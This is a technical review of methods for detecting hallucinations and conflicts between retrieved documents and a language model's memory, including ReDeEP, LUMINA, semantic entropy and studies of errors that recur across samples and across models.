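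The same paper shows that irrelevant retrieved text can also reduce accuracy. Accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 71% to 56% when the researchers swapped key entities in the passage, and to 59% when they added passages on related but irrelevant subjects. Even a perfect conflict detector would miss the harm from irrelevant text. Such text also made the hidden states for agreement and conflict less distinct, which is why the method filters statements first.

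*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains two separate encoders to produce embeddings. One learns to place statements on the same subject close together, and the other to place only statements of the same fact close together. Two contradictory statements should therefore be close together in the first encoder's embeddings and far apart in the second's. The method applies both encoders to the question and the document, and adds the language model's estimate of whether it can answer the question unaided.

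On a test set built from 5,000 Wikidata facts, this approach detected conflicts with an AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.779 for prompting a model to find them. The target was again whether a conflict existed. But the encoders have no access to the language model's memory. A question such as "When does the library close?" contains no closing time for a document to contradict, so the high score may reflect an ability to compare statements more than an ability to detect conflict with memory.

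### ReDeEP: measuring the balance between document and memory

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) try to detect answers that the retrieved document does not support. They assume the document is accurate and relevant, and state that conflicts between it and the model's memory can lead to such answers but do not always. Their method therefore looks for signs that the model relied too little on the document and too much on memory.

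It takes the question, the document and the finished answer, and reads two kinds of component inside the model. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and feed-forward networks appear to store much of what the model learned in training. For each token of the answer, the method computes two scores:

- The external context score uses the 10% of document tokens that an attention head weights most heavily. It averages their final hidden states and measures the similarity to the hidden state of the answer token.
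- The parametric knowledge score uses the logit lens to obtain predictions just before and just after a feed-forward network, and takes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them.

The warning score is a weighted sum of the parametric knowledge scores minus a weighted sum of the external context scores, averaged over the answer. A variant compares whole chunks of text instead of single tokens. The researchers used answers already marked as supported or unsupported to find which heads and layers matter.

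In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher external context scores on supported answers than on unsupported ones. In 77.5% of the cases where the answer was unsupported, attention had still gone to the relevant passage, and the information was lost later in the computation. Sun and colleagues also disturbed the heads and networks they had identified. This damaged the model's predictions more than disturbing similar components nearby, which is better evidence for the mechanism than a correlation alone.

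The main test used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported passages in answers, news summaries and texts written from data. Across three Llama models, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. For each model, the better of the two variants beat the semantic entropy probe by 0.02 to 0.05. On a second dataset with accurate documents, the chunk variant beat the probe by at least 0.13.

### LUMINA: replacing the document with a random one

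*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) has the same target but avoids selecting particular heads and layers. It runs the model on the finished answer twice, once with the retrieved document and once with a random one. If the answer depends on the retrieved document, the next-token distributions should differ.

The distance between the distributions is the maximum mean discrepancy, which takes account of how similar the tokens are. Its square is

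average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q,

where the averages weight tokens by their probabilities. In the library example, with the random document leaving the model at its remembered probabilities, the squared distance is 0.98 × (1 − k), where k is the similarity between the tokens for 4 p.m. and 5 p.m. It is 0.49 if k is 0.5, the value for unrelated tokens, but only 0.10 if k is 0.9. This is sensible when two tokens are synonyms. When they are different numbers, it can make a decisive change look small.

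LUMINA lowers its warning score when the distance is large, because a large distance is used as a sign that the model used the document. In a conflict detector such as AdaCAD, it is instead a sign that the document and memory disagree.

To estimate the use of memory, the method checks how late the model settles on its token. At each layer l, the logit lens gives the probability of the token that the model finally ranks highest. Let r be that probability divided by its final value, capped at 1, and let H be the entropy of the layer's prediction. The measure is

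(sum of l × (1 − r)) / (sum of l / H),

taken over all layers before the last. If the favourite emerges only in the late layers, the measure is high, which Yeh and colleagues interpret as heavier use of memory. They reduce it when the written token was not the model's favourite. The warning score for a token is half of this value minus half of the distance, and the score for an answer is the average over its tokens.

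They tested four predictions of this interpretation, including that the memory measure should be higher without a document. All four held with high statistical significance, but each test used more than 65,000 tokens, so even a small difference would have been significant.

The table gives average AUROCs for detecting unsupported answers. HalluRAG consists of questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia sentences.

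| Method | RAGTruth, four models | HalluRAG, three models |
|---|---|---|
| LUMINA | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| ReDeEP | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| EigenScore, 20 samples | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples | 0.51 | 0.69 |

EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT both compare repeated samples, so these results support the claim that sampling can miss errors once a document is in the prompt. The evidence is not conclusive, because RAGTruth includes summaries, and two good summaries of the same article can mention different facts. The comparison also omits semantic entropy. Length-normalised entropy, which does not separate document from memory, comes within 0.05 of LUMINA on RAGTruth.

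The HalluRAG figures are uncertain because they come from few answers. The published precision and recall values imply about 79 test answers per model, of which only 10 to 20 were unsupported. LUMINA's best result, an AUROC of 0.99 for Mistral, seems to be based on only 10 unsupported answers. On RAGTruth, which has about 450 answers per model, scores for the same method differ between papers by more than LUMINA's lead over ReDeEP. For example, P(True) scores 0.71 for the smaller Llama 2 model in the tests by Sun and colleagues and 0.52 in those by Yeh and colleagues.

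Averaging hides errors here too, because one false sentence barely changes the average score of a summary that otherwise follows the article. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 50 unsupported answers that their method missed, and 64% were summaries with generally low warning scores. Among 50 false alarms, 24% involved poor documents, which had forced the model to rely on memory or to reply that it could not answer. The method would also miss the error in the misprinted leaflet, since copying 7 p.m. from it looks like good use of the document and would produce a low score.

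### Access to the model

| Method | Access required | Target in its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | Text only | Not tested in these papers |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, as in *AdaCAD* | Next-token distributions | Quality of the adjusted answer |
| FIDES, by Yu and colleagues | Next-token distributions and hidden states | Following the document; locating answer tokens |
| Probe in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* | Hidden states | Existence of a conflict |
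| Encoders by Ye and colleagues | None for the encoders; the model's own estimate of answerability | Existence of a conflict |
| ReDeEP, by Sun and colleagues | Attention weights and hidden states | Unsupported answer |
| LUMINA, by Yeh and colleagues | Next-token distributions and hidden states | Unsupported answer |

Users of commercial models usually cannot read hidden states, but they can have an open model score the commercial model's answer. Yeh and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and some open models gave stable results regardless of which model had written the answers. This method uses the open model's memory in place of the commercial model's. That may be good enough for checking whether a document supports an answer, but it is riskier for detecting a context-memory conflict, because the two models may have learned different facts.

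Comparing the model's answers with and without the document avoids that problem and does not require access to the model's internals. But neither Sun and colleagues nor Yeh and colleagues used this comparison as a baseline, so their results do not show how much the internal measurements add to it.

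## Whether agreement across samples shows that an answer is right

It seems reasonable to trust an answer more when ten samples all agree on it than when they give five different answers, and the 2023 tests of semantic entropy support this. Critics reply that every sample comes from the same model. If training left that model nearly certain that the library closes at 4 p.m., all ten samples will repeat the mistake, and drawing a hundred would not help. Both sides accept that agreement and correctness tend to go together, but they disagree about how many unanimous answers are wrong.

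### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted these errors. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong answer counted as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error if any differed. They tested nine Qwen and Llama chat models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia questions and on science questions from SciQ.

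Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. In a made-up example, a small model gets 60 of 100 questions right and makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones, while a larger model gets 80 right and makes 10 errors of each kind. If all samples agree on three-quarters of each model's right answers, the small model gives 55 unanimous answers, of which 18% are wrong, and the larger one gives 70, of which 14% are wrong. The larger model's unanimous answers are slightly more reliable, but agreement is a less informative signal for that model. Keeping only unanimous answers lowers the small model's error rate from 40% to 18%, and the larger model's only from 20% to 14%.

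Tan and colleagues also measured how well several scores detect each kind of error. The table gives the scores' AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, and their averages across four models and both question sets.

| Score | Llama on SciQ, inconsistent errors | Llama on SciQ, self-consistent errors | Average, inconsistent errors | Average, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
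| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The low AUROC for semantic entropy results largely from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They chose self-consistent errors for having no disagreement between samples, so the entropy of these errors should be close to zero. Each one ties with every right answer whose entropy is also zero and ranks below all the others. The AUROC is therefore half the share of right answers with zero entropy, which cannot exceed 0.5. The reported 0.46 would result if 92% of the right answers had zero entropy. The same selection inflates the 0.88 for inconsistent errors, because each of them has at least one sample that disagrees. The frequency of self-consistent errors is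 the more important finding.

P(True) gives a fairer comparison because the selection did not use it. Its average falls from 0.79 to 0.66, so self-consistent errors are harder to detect even for a score that ignores disagreement. An average of 0.66 is still better than guessing, and the probe reaches 0.75 on questions from a dataset it was not trained on. The hidden states behind a self-consistent error can therefore differ from those behind a right answer enough to help reveal the error, although the probe needs answers marked right or wrong to learn the difference.

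The count of self-consistent errors also depends on the temperature. If a model gives 4 p.m. a probability of 0.9 and 5 p.m. a probability of 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.988 and 0.012. The chance that all 15 samples give 4 p.m. then rises from 21% to 83%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues classed as self-consistent would probably have shown disagreement at a temperature of 1.

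Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only confabulations and explicitly excluded systematic mistakes, so such mistakes don't refute their claim. But whether a user should trust an answer with an entropy of zero depends on how common those mistakes are.

Farquhar and colleagues' results suggest that self-consistent errors may not grow as a share of all errors as fast as Tan and colleagues' counts imply. The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by their shares. With the Llama figures above, it would fall from 0.78 to 0.67 if self-consistent errors grew from a quarter of all errors to half. Farquhar and colleagues found no such fall as models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which may explain part of the difference.

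### Confident errors about facts the model knows

Old web pages in the training data are not the only source of confident errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again with a different introduction. One introduction was written in the voice of a child who wanted help with a school project. Another described two students taking a test, contained a few spelling mistakes and said that guessing was better than leaving a blank.

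Some answers changed from right to wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured the certainty of these wrong answers by token probability, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. They calculated semantic entropy with the flawed 2023 formula, but the two token measures show the same pattern.

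*HACK*, a follow-up paper by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), suggests that such errors are uncommon but can occur with ordinary prompts. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt began with an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Across four kinds of introduction, three models gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they knew. If 10% to 40% of those answers are confident, a model is confidently wrong on between 0.4% and 6% of the questions it can answer. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, so the introduction may not account for the whole change.

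These errors should be easier to expose than an outdated closing time. The model gives the right answer to one version of the prompt and the wrong answer to another, so samples drawn from several versions would disagree even if repeated samples from one version do not. In the first paper, only 7% to 27% of the errors that semantic entropy rated as certain under either introduction occurred under both. That overlap is larger than chance would produce, but rewording the prompt could still expose most of these errors. It would not expose the library's outdated closing time, because the model would have learned 4 p.m. as the answer to every version of the question.

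### Post-training and the spread of samples

Agreement is a weaker signal if training makes a model give the same answer more often without making it right more often. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Participants in a graduate computing course had drawn the samples at a temperature of 1, with 50 per question. Half of the tests used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions.

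On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 model gave more consistent answers than its smaller versions did. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, almost as often as in all cases (52%). High agreement was a better sign of a right answer for GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. With that prompt, mini's majority answer was wrong in 42% of cases overall and 28% of cases with high agreement.

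Ding found a similar contrast in a small test of Anthropic's models, with 48 questions and ten samples each. The error rate fell from 37% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when agreement was high, but only from 42% to 36% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of them. The samples were therefore agreeing partly on a letter, which cannot happen when the model writes out an answer. On competition mathematics, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, agreement tracked correctness more closely for every model.

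Ding suggests that post-training may have concentrated the model's probability on one answer, but did not test this. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, by Simhi and colleagues, offers a more direct comparison of models before and after instruction tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter base version of Mistral, about 20% of wrong answers to known questions began with a token whose probability was at least 0.5. After tuning, about 20% began with a token whose probability was at least 0.9. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which a model's outputs for the same task varied little, especially after RLHF. Changing the temperature or the prompt did not solve this.

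None of these comparisons isolates a reward for agreement, but its likely effect can be calculated. Suppose a model gives the outdated closing time of 4 p.m. a probability of 0.6, and training that rewards the majority answer multiplies its odds by ten. The probability rises to 0.94, and the chance that ten samples all give 4 p.m. rises from 0.6% to 52%. About half the time, then, there would be no disagreement between samples to warn that the answer is wrong. In the 2025 work on self-feedback, rewarding a model's own confidence improved calibration, but that result does not show how often wrong answers still vary between samples.

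### Errors that follow from earlier errors

In a long answer, one false statement can lead to others. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working them out, such as whether a large number is prime. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then gave reasons for that answer. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false claim that it equals 13 × 745. When Zhang and colleagues asked each model about its false supporting claims in a new conversation, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%. These are old models, and the questions were designed to cause the problem. But the experiment shows that a model can make a false claim to stay consistent with its earlier text, even if it would reject that claim when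 asked about it separately.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied whether semantic entropy detects these later errors. Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, and a version of Claude with web search split each answer into claims and checked them. The table compares initial fabrications with those that directly followed another fabrication. Entropies use natural logarithms.

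| Parameters | Entropy, initial | Entropy, follow-on | Number, initial | Number, follow-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for follow-on fabrications than for initial ones. Follow-on fabrications were nearly four times as numerous overall, but that ratio depends heavily on the smallest model. The 0.6-billion-parameter model produced six follow-on fabrications for each initial one, while the 8-billion-parameter model produced only 2.2. However, the tendency of one error to lead to another grew with model size. In answers that contained both true and false claims, the 8-billion-parameter model fabricated 50% of the claims that came after a false one and 29% of those that came after a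 true one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%.

The entropies may be low because most other answers never mention the subject of the claim, which would be less worrying than confidence. Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt, sorted those answers by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and took the entropy of the three-way split. Answers that never mention the subject fall into the third group. If 24 answers do neither and one supports the claim, the entropy is 0.17, and if the split is 22 to 3, it is 0.37. Suppose one biography falsely says that Edith Marlow studied in Leeds and then names her tutor there. Most other samples will not mention a tutor, so the second claim gets a low entropy even though the model would not consistently name the same tutor. The 2024 method for long answers avoids this by asking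 new questions about every claim. The table also leaves out true claims, so it does not show how many fabrications a given threshold would miss.

Chakrabarti supports the measurements with a mathematical argument. For each possible next token, let

δ = log(model's probability) − log(reference model's probability),

where the reference is a larger and more reliable model. The average of δ² equals the square of the average of δ plus the variance of δ. Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk" and points out that no score calculated from the first model alone can measure it. For example, suppose the model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.9 and "York" 0.1. Its entropy is 0.33. If the reference model gives the same probabilities, the variance is zero. If it gives the reverse, the variance is 1.74, but the first model's entropy is still 0.33.

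The mathematics is correct, but it does not rule out using a score from the first model as a warning signal, which only requires that the score tend to be high when the risk is high. It shows that a comparison with a better model requires that model, which is true of any such comparison, including the average of δ. Chakrabarti's own measurements show that entropy and risk rise together at the start of the first fabrication. Entropy then loses half of its increase within one token, while risk takes three to five tokens to do so. The evidence against single-model scores is therefore strongest for text that builds on an earlier mistake.

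### Asking a second model

Asking a second model may expose a mistake that the first model keeps repeating. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters made self-consistent errors, and found that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. *HACK* also found little overlap. On questions whose answers both models knew, the two shared 9% to 16% of the errors that either made, which is still more than the 2% to 7% expected from independent errors at the rates in the study.

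Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better detector. They run the first model's answer through a second model, use a probe to turn the second model's hidden states into a score, and take a weighted average of that score and the one from the first model's own probe. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on a different question set. Most of the benefit seems to come from using a larger model. For errors by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on SciQ, its own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 0.845 at best, while adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.879. The Llama model's probe alone reached 0.874. Someone with access to the larger model might do better to ask it the question directly.

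Other researchers report much more overlap. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models overlapped more, even after allowing for whether the same company had made them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

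These figures conflict less than they appear to, because they have different denominators. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 9.6% is a share of all the self-consistent errors that one model made. For example, if a second model also fails on 30% of the questions that produced those errors, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 18% of the first model's errors. Multiple-choice questions also make matching errors more likely, because they offer few wrong answers. Tan and colleagues used open answers and required the second model to repeat the error in every sample, which is a stricter test.

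Models can still make the same mistakes when answers are open-ended. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined references to things that do not exist in code written in the programming language Rust. Of the invented module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data are a likely cause. Similarly, two models that learned the library's hours from the same old page would both answer 4 p.m. Using more models may also help less than comparisons of pairs suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found some open-ended problems that no tested model solved, and estimates based on pairwise correlations understated how often all the models failed together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

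Choosing models from different developers may also help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims (p₁ = p₂ = 0.2) and their errors are independent, they will both accept 4% of the false claims. That share rises to 8.2% if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.26, and to 9.8% if it is 0.36. In the experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from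 8.4% to 8.9%. The second model's accuracy mattered more than which family it came from.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Two models that each accept both claims must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers look like agreement on the truth, so the check gives only a minimum count of shared errors and misses the most consistent ones.

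It is unclear whether models in 2026 share more errors than their predecessors. Kim and colleagues found a link between accuracy and overlap, which suggests that they might. So does Ding's small test, in which GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions that both got wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance. In *HalluScore* (2026), however, GPT-5 had fewer hallucinations than other models and shared fewer of them, while Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet had an overlap of 61.6%. That test measured whether models failed on the same questions, so the overlap can include cases where they gave different wrong answers, and such disagreement would still warn of an error. None of these studies repeats Tan and colleagues' count with newer models, so the 9.6% figure still comes from a single pair of older models.

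## Whether a conflict shows which source is wrong

A context-memory conflict does not show whether the document or the model's memory is right. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give an example of each case. A model trained before the 2026 men's World Cup final has Argentina stored as the world champions, so a document correctly reporting that Spain won the final contradicts its memory. A prompt falsely stating that the capital of Poland is London also contradicts the model's memory.

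Researchers disagree about what a model should do when retrieved text conflicts with its memory. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, treat keeping the remembered answer as a failure, because users expect answers to match the retrieved text. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, argue that a model should judge which source is right rather than blindly repeat the text it receives.

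Which source deserves more trust depends on how often each one is right. Suppose a model's memory is right on 80% of questions, its errors are unrelated to those in the documents, and two wrong answers never match. The table shows each kind of conflict as a share of all questions.

| | Documents right 95% of the time | Documents right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the document is right | 19% | 12% |
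| Only memory is right | 4% | 32% |
| Neither is right | 1% | 8% |

The document is right in 79% of conflicts (19 out of 24) when the retrieved documents are good, but in only 23% (12 out of 52) when they are poor. The same warning is therefore a reason to trust the document in one system and the model's memory in the other.

Most experiments resemble the case in the second column, because researchers create conflicts by writing false documents. Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in text that a search actually retrieves, and that artificial datasets exaggerate how often models reject a document. The experiments can show what influences a model's choice, but their percentages are poor estimates of how often the model goes wrong in actual use.

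### How often models follow the document

Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by swapping names in passages. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary of their result in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models kept the remembered answer about 47% of the time.

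The results in the 2021 paper vary too much for one percentage to describe them. Longpre and colleagues measured the memorization ratio, which is

remembered answers / (remembered answers + answers from the document).

For the main model, the ratio was 29.5% on questions it had seen in training, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. On the familiar questions, the ratio rose from below 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. Adding passages with swapped names to the training data reduced the main model's ratio from 29.5% to 2.6%.

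Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names left clues to the original answer. In one example, London became the capital of the USA in the edited text, but it also had the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. To remove such clues, they had ChatGPT write new passages supporting a different answer. When the prompt contained only these passages, ChatGPT kept its remembered answer 3.7% of the time, which is where the often-quoted 96% figure for following the document comes from. GPT-4 kept its answer 8.9% of the time, and Google's PaLM 2 15.8%.

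Following the new passage was often the right choice. For example, ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff from memory as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, while the passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Without documents, ChatGPT answered 44.6% of the original questions correctly and 44.4% incorrectly. When its answer was wrong, Xie and colleagues wrote a passage supporting the true one. About half of the conflicts would therefore have involved a true passage, before they filtered out unsuitable examples. A model that follows 96% of the passages in such a mixture accepts true and false ones at almost the same rate.

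Models behaved differently when the prompt also contained a passage supporting their memory. With one passage on each side, GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 65% of the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, although ChatGPT kept its answer only 43% of the time, less than an even split. Another test gives clearer evidence of bias in ChatGPT, which needed an argument to change its answer but not to keep it. Reducing the opposing passage to a bare statement of its answer raised ChatGPT's share of remembered answers from 43% to 80%, while reducing the supporting passage in the same way left the share at 44%.

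### Prior commitment, familiarity and instructions

Jeripity Venkata tries to reconcile these results by separating three situations. In the first, the model is given only a document, and the document's coherence matters most. In the second, the model's own answer is also a candidate, and how well the model has learned the fact matters most. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

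The main experiment tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works. Each document was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. To create the second situation, Jeripity Venkata put the model's earlier answer into the conversation and then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed with it. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last column comes from a separate test with 100 questions.

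| Model | Sentence alone | After committing to an answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

After committing to an answer, most models followed the false sentence less often on well-known facts. Claude followed it 95% of the time for subjects in the bottom third by Wikipedia page views and 72% of the time for subjects in the top third. Gemini's rate barely changed.

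The instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models did so essentially every time. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini could also usually keep to memory when told to (last column). But such instructions do not always work. Jeripity Venkata cites a result from *Task Matters* (2025) in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included a plausible conflicting text.

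The explanation for the gap between 47% and 96% is plausible, but this experiment does not test it, because every document was a similar short sentence. Xie and colleagues provide better evidence, since they tried both swapped names and coherent passages on the same models. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that replacing a bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 of their models more likely to give the document's answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. But rewording the question alone could change a model's reliance on memory by 80 points or more, so coherence is only one of several influences.

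A model that keeps its remembered answer can still be wrong. Claude answered only 52% of the 450 questions correctly without a document, so in nearly half of its conflicts both sources were wrong. In a version of the test where the prompt only reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence 57% of the time when that answer was right and 83% when it was wrong. For the other four models, the difference was not statistically significant, so whether they followed the sentence gave little indication of whether their memory was right.

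### Confidence in memory and plausibility of the document

*ClashEval* includes true documents that correct a model's wrong memory and false documents that contradict a right one. Its 1,294 questions cover drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. For each question, Wu and colleagues took a document containing the correct answer and made several altered copies, with changes ranging from slight to absurd.

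When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. The reference answer is 30 mg.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o accepted the correct dose, but it also accepted 45 mg, which is 50% more than the true maximum. It rejected the other three doses and returned to its own wrong answer. Across the dataset, too, models were less likely to follow a document the further its answer was from the expected one. This offers some protection against absurd documents, but little against a believable misprint. In the library example, a model might reject a closing time of 3 a.m. but accept 7 p.m.

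When only the document was right, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, both adopted its answer 90% of the time. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o still adopted the document's answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus.

The model was also less likely to follow the document when it was more confident in its remembered answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average token probability of the answer the model gave without a document. Raising this probability by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even the strongest effect is modest, since going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the chance by 45 points.

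One way to choose between the sources is to have the system answer once with the document and once without it, then keep the answer with the higher average token probability. Answers given with a document nearly always have high probabilities, so a second version compares percentiles, ranking each answer's probability among those of other answers given the same way, with or without a document. For GPT-4o, accuracy on questions where at least one source was right rose from 61.5% to 69.3% with the first version and to 75.4% with the second.

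For GPT-4o, the second version reduced the rate of wrongly following the document from 30.4% to 10.7%, but raised the rate of wrongly keeping to memory from 2.1% to 8.5%. By these figures, this version raises accuracy only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of the conflicts where one source is right. In the earlier example with good documents, that share is 17% (4 out of 23), so the correction would slightly lower accuracy. With poor documents, the share is 73%, and the correction would raise it considerably.

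### Facts that change, and what semantic entropy adds

If confidence affects the choice, semantic entropy measured before the model reads the document might predict whether the document will change its answer. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this on three chat models with about 7 billion parameters. They used 2,500 questions about static facts, 2,495 about facts that change over time and 694 about disputable facts. They estimated how often a fact changes by counting edits to it in Wikidata, an open database of facts.

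Persuasion here is measured as the average KL divergence between the model's answers with and without the document. For Llama 2 on the changing facts, persuasion had a correlation of 0.003 with semantic entropy, which is practically zero, and −0.27 with the number of edits. Documents therefore tended to shift the model's answers less on facts with more edits. This second relationship is real but weak, since the number of edits accounts for about 7% of the variation in persuasion (0.27² ≈ 0.07).

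A simpler count, of how often a model switched to the document's answer, shows the same pattern. Llama 2 switched in 78% of cases for static facts and 61% for changing ones, and the other two models showed similar gaps. A user would want the opposite, because a new document should rarely change a well-supported answer about a static fact, such as a person's place of birth, but should often change an answer about opening hours.

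The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence against semantic entropy than it seems, because Marjanović and colleagues used the flawed 2023 formula. They drew ten samples per question, so the entropy of the meaning clusters could not exceed log 10, or about 2.3. Their average score for Llama 2 on changing facts was 17.4. A score that high must largely reflect how improbable each wording was, so the test is a poor measure of disagreement between samples. The models also knew few of the answers. Without a document, Llama 2 answered only 13% of the static questions and 10% of the changing ones correctly, so many of the conflicts were between a document and a guess or error.

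The result for changing facts is also uncertain. Jeripity Venkata counted Wikidata edits for the subjects of the 450 questions and found that the number of edits did not help predict which documents the models followed, while the subject's popularity did. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Jeripity Venkata counted edits to everything about a subject, such as a film, instead of edits to the one fact in question, and most of those facts never change.

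Combining the two signals doesn't always reveal which source is wrong. Suppose a model is asked about a library's hours. It answers 4 p.m. in all ten samples without a document, and the retrieved page gives 5 p.m. The semantic entropy is zero and there is a clear conflict. The page is right if the library has changed its hours, but memory is right if the hours are the same and the page contains a misprint. Both signals have the same values either way, so no formula that uses only these signals can distinguish the cases.

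Sampling answers without the document can show whether the model remembers a fact or is guessing. If the samples disagree, the document is the only real evidence. If they all agree, the system needs more information to choose between the memory and the document, such as the document's date, a second independent source, or whether facts of this kind change. A recent official page should usually outweigh a confident memory of opening hours, but the system should usually trust the memory if the question is about the capital of Poland.

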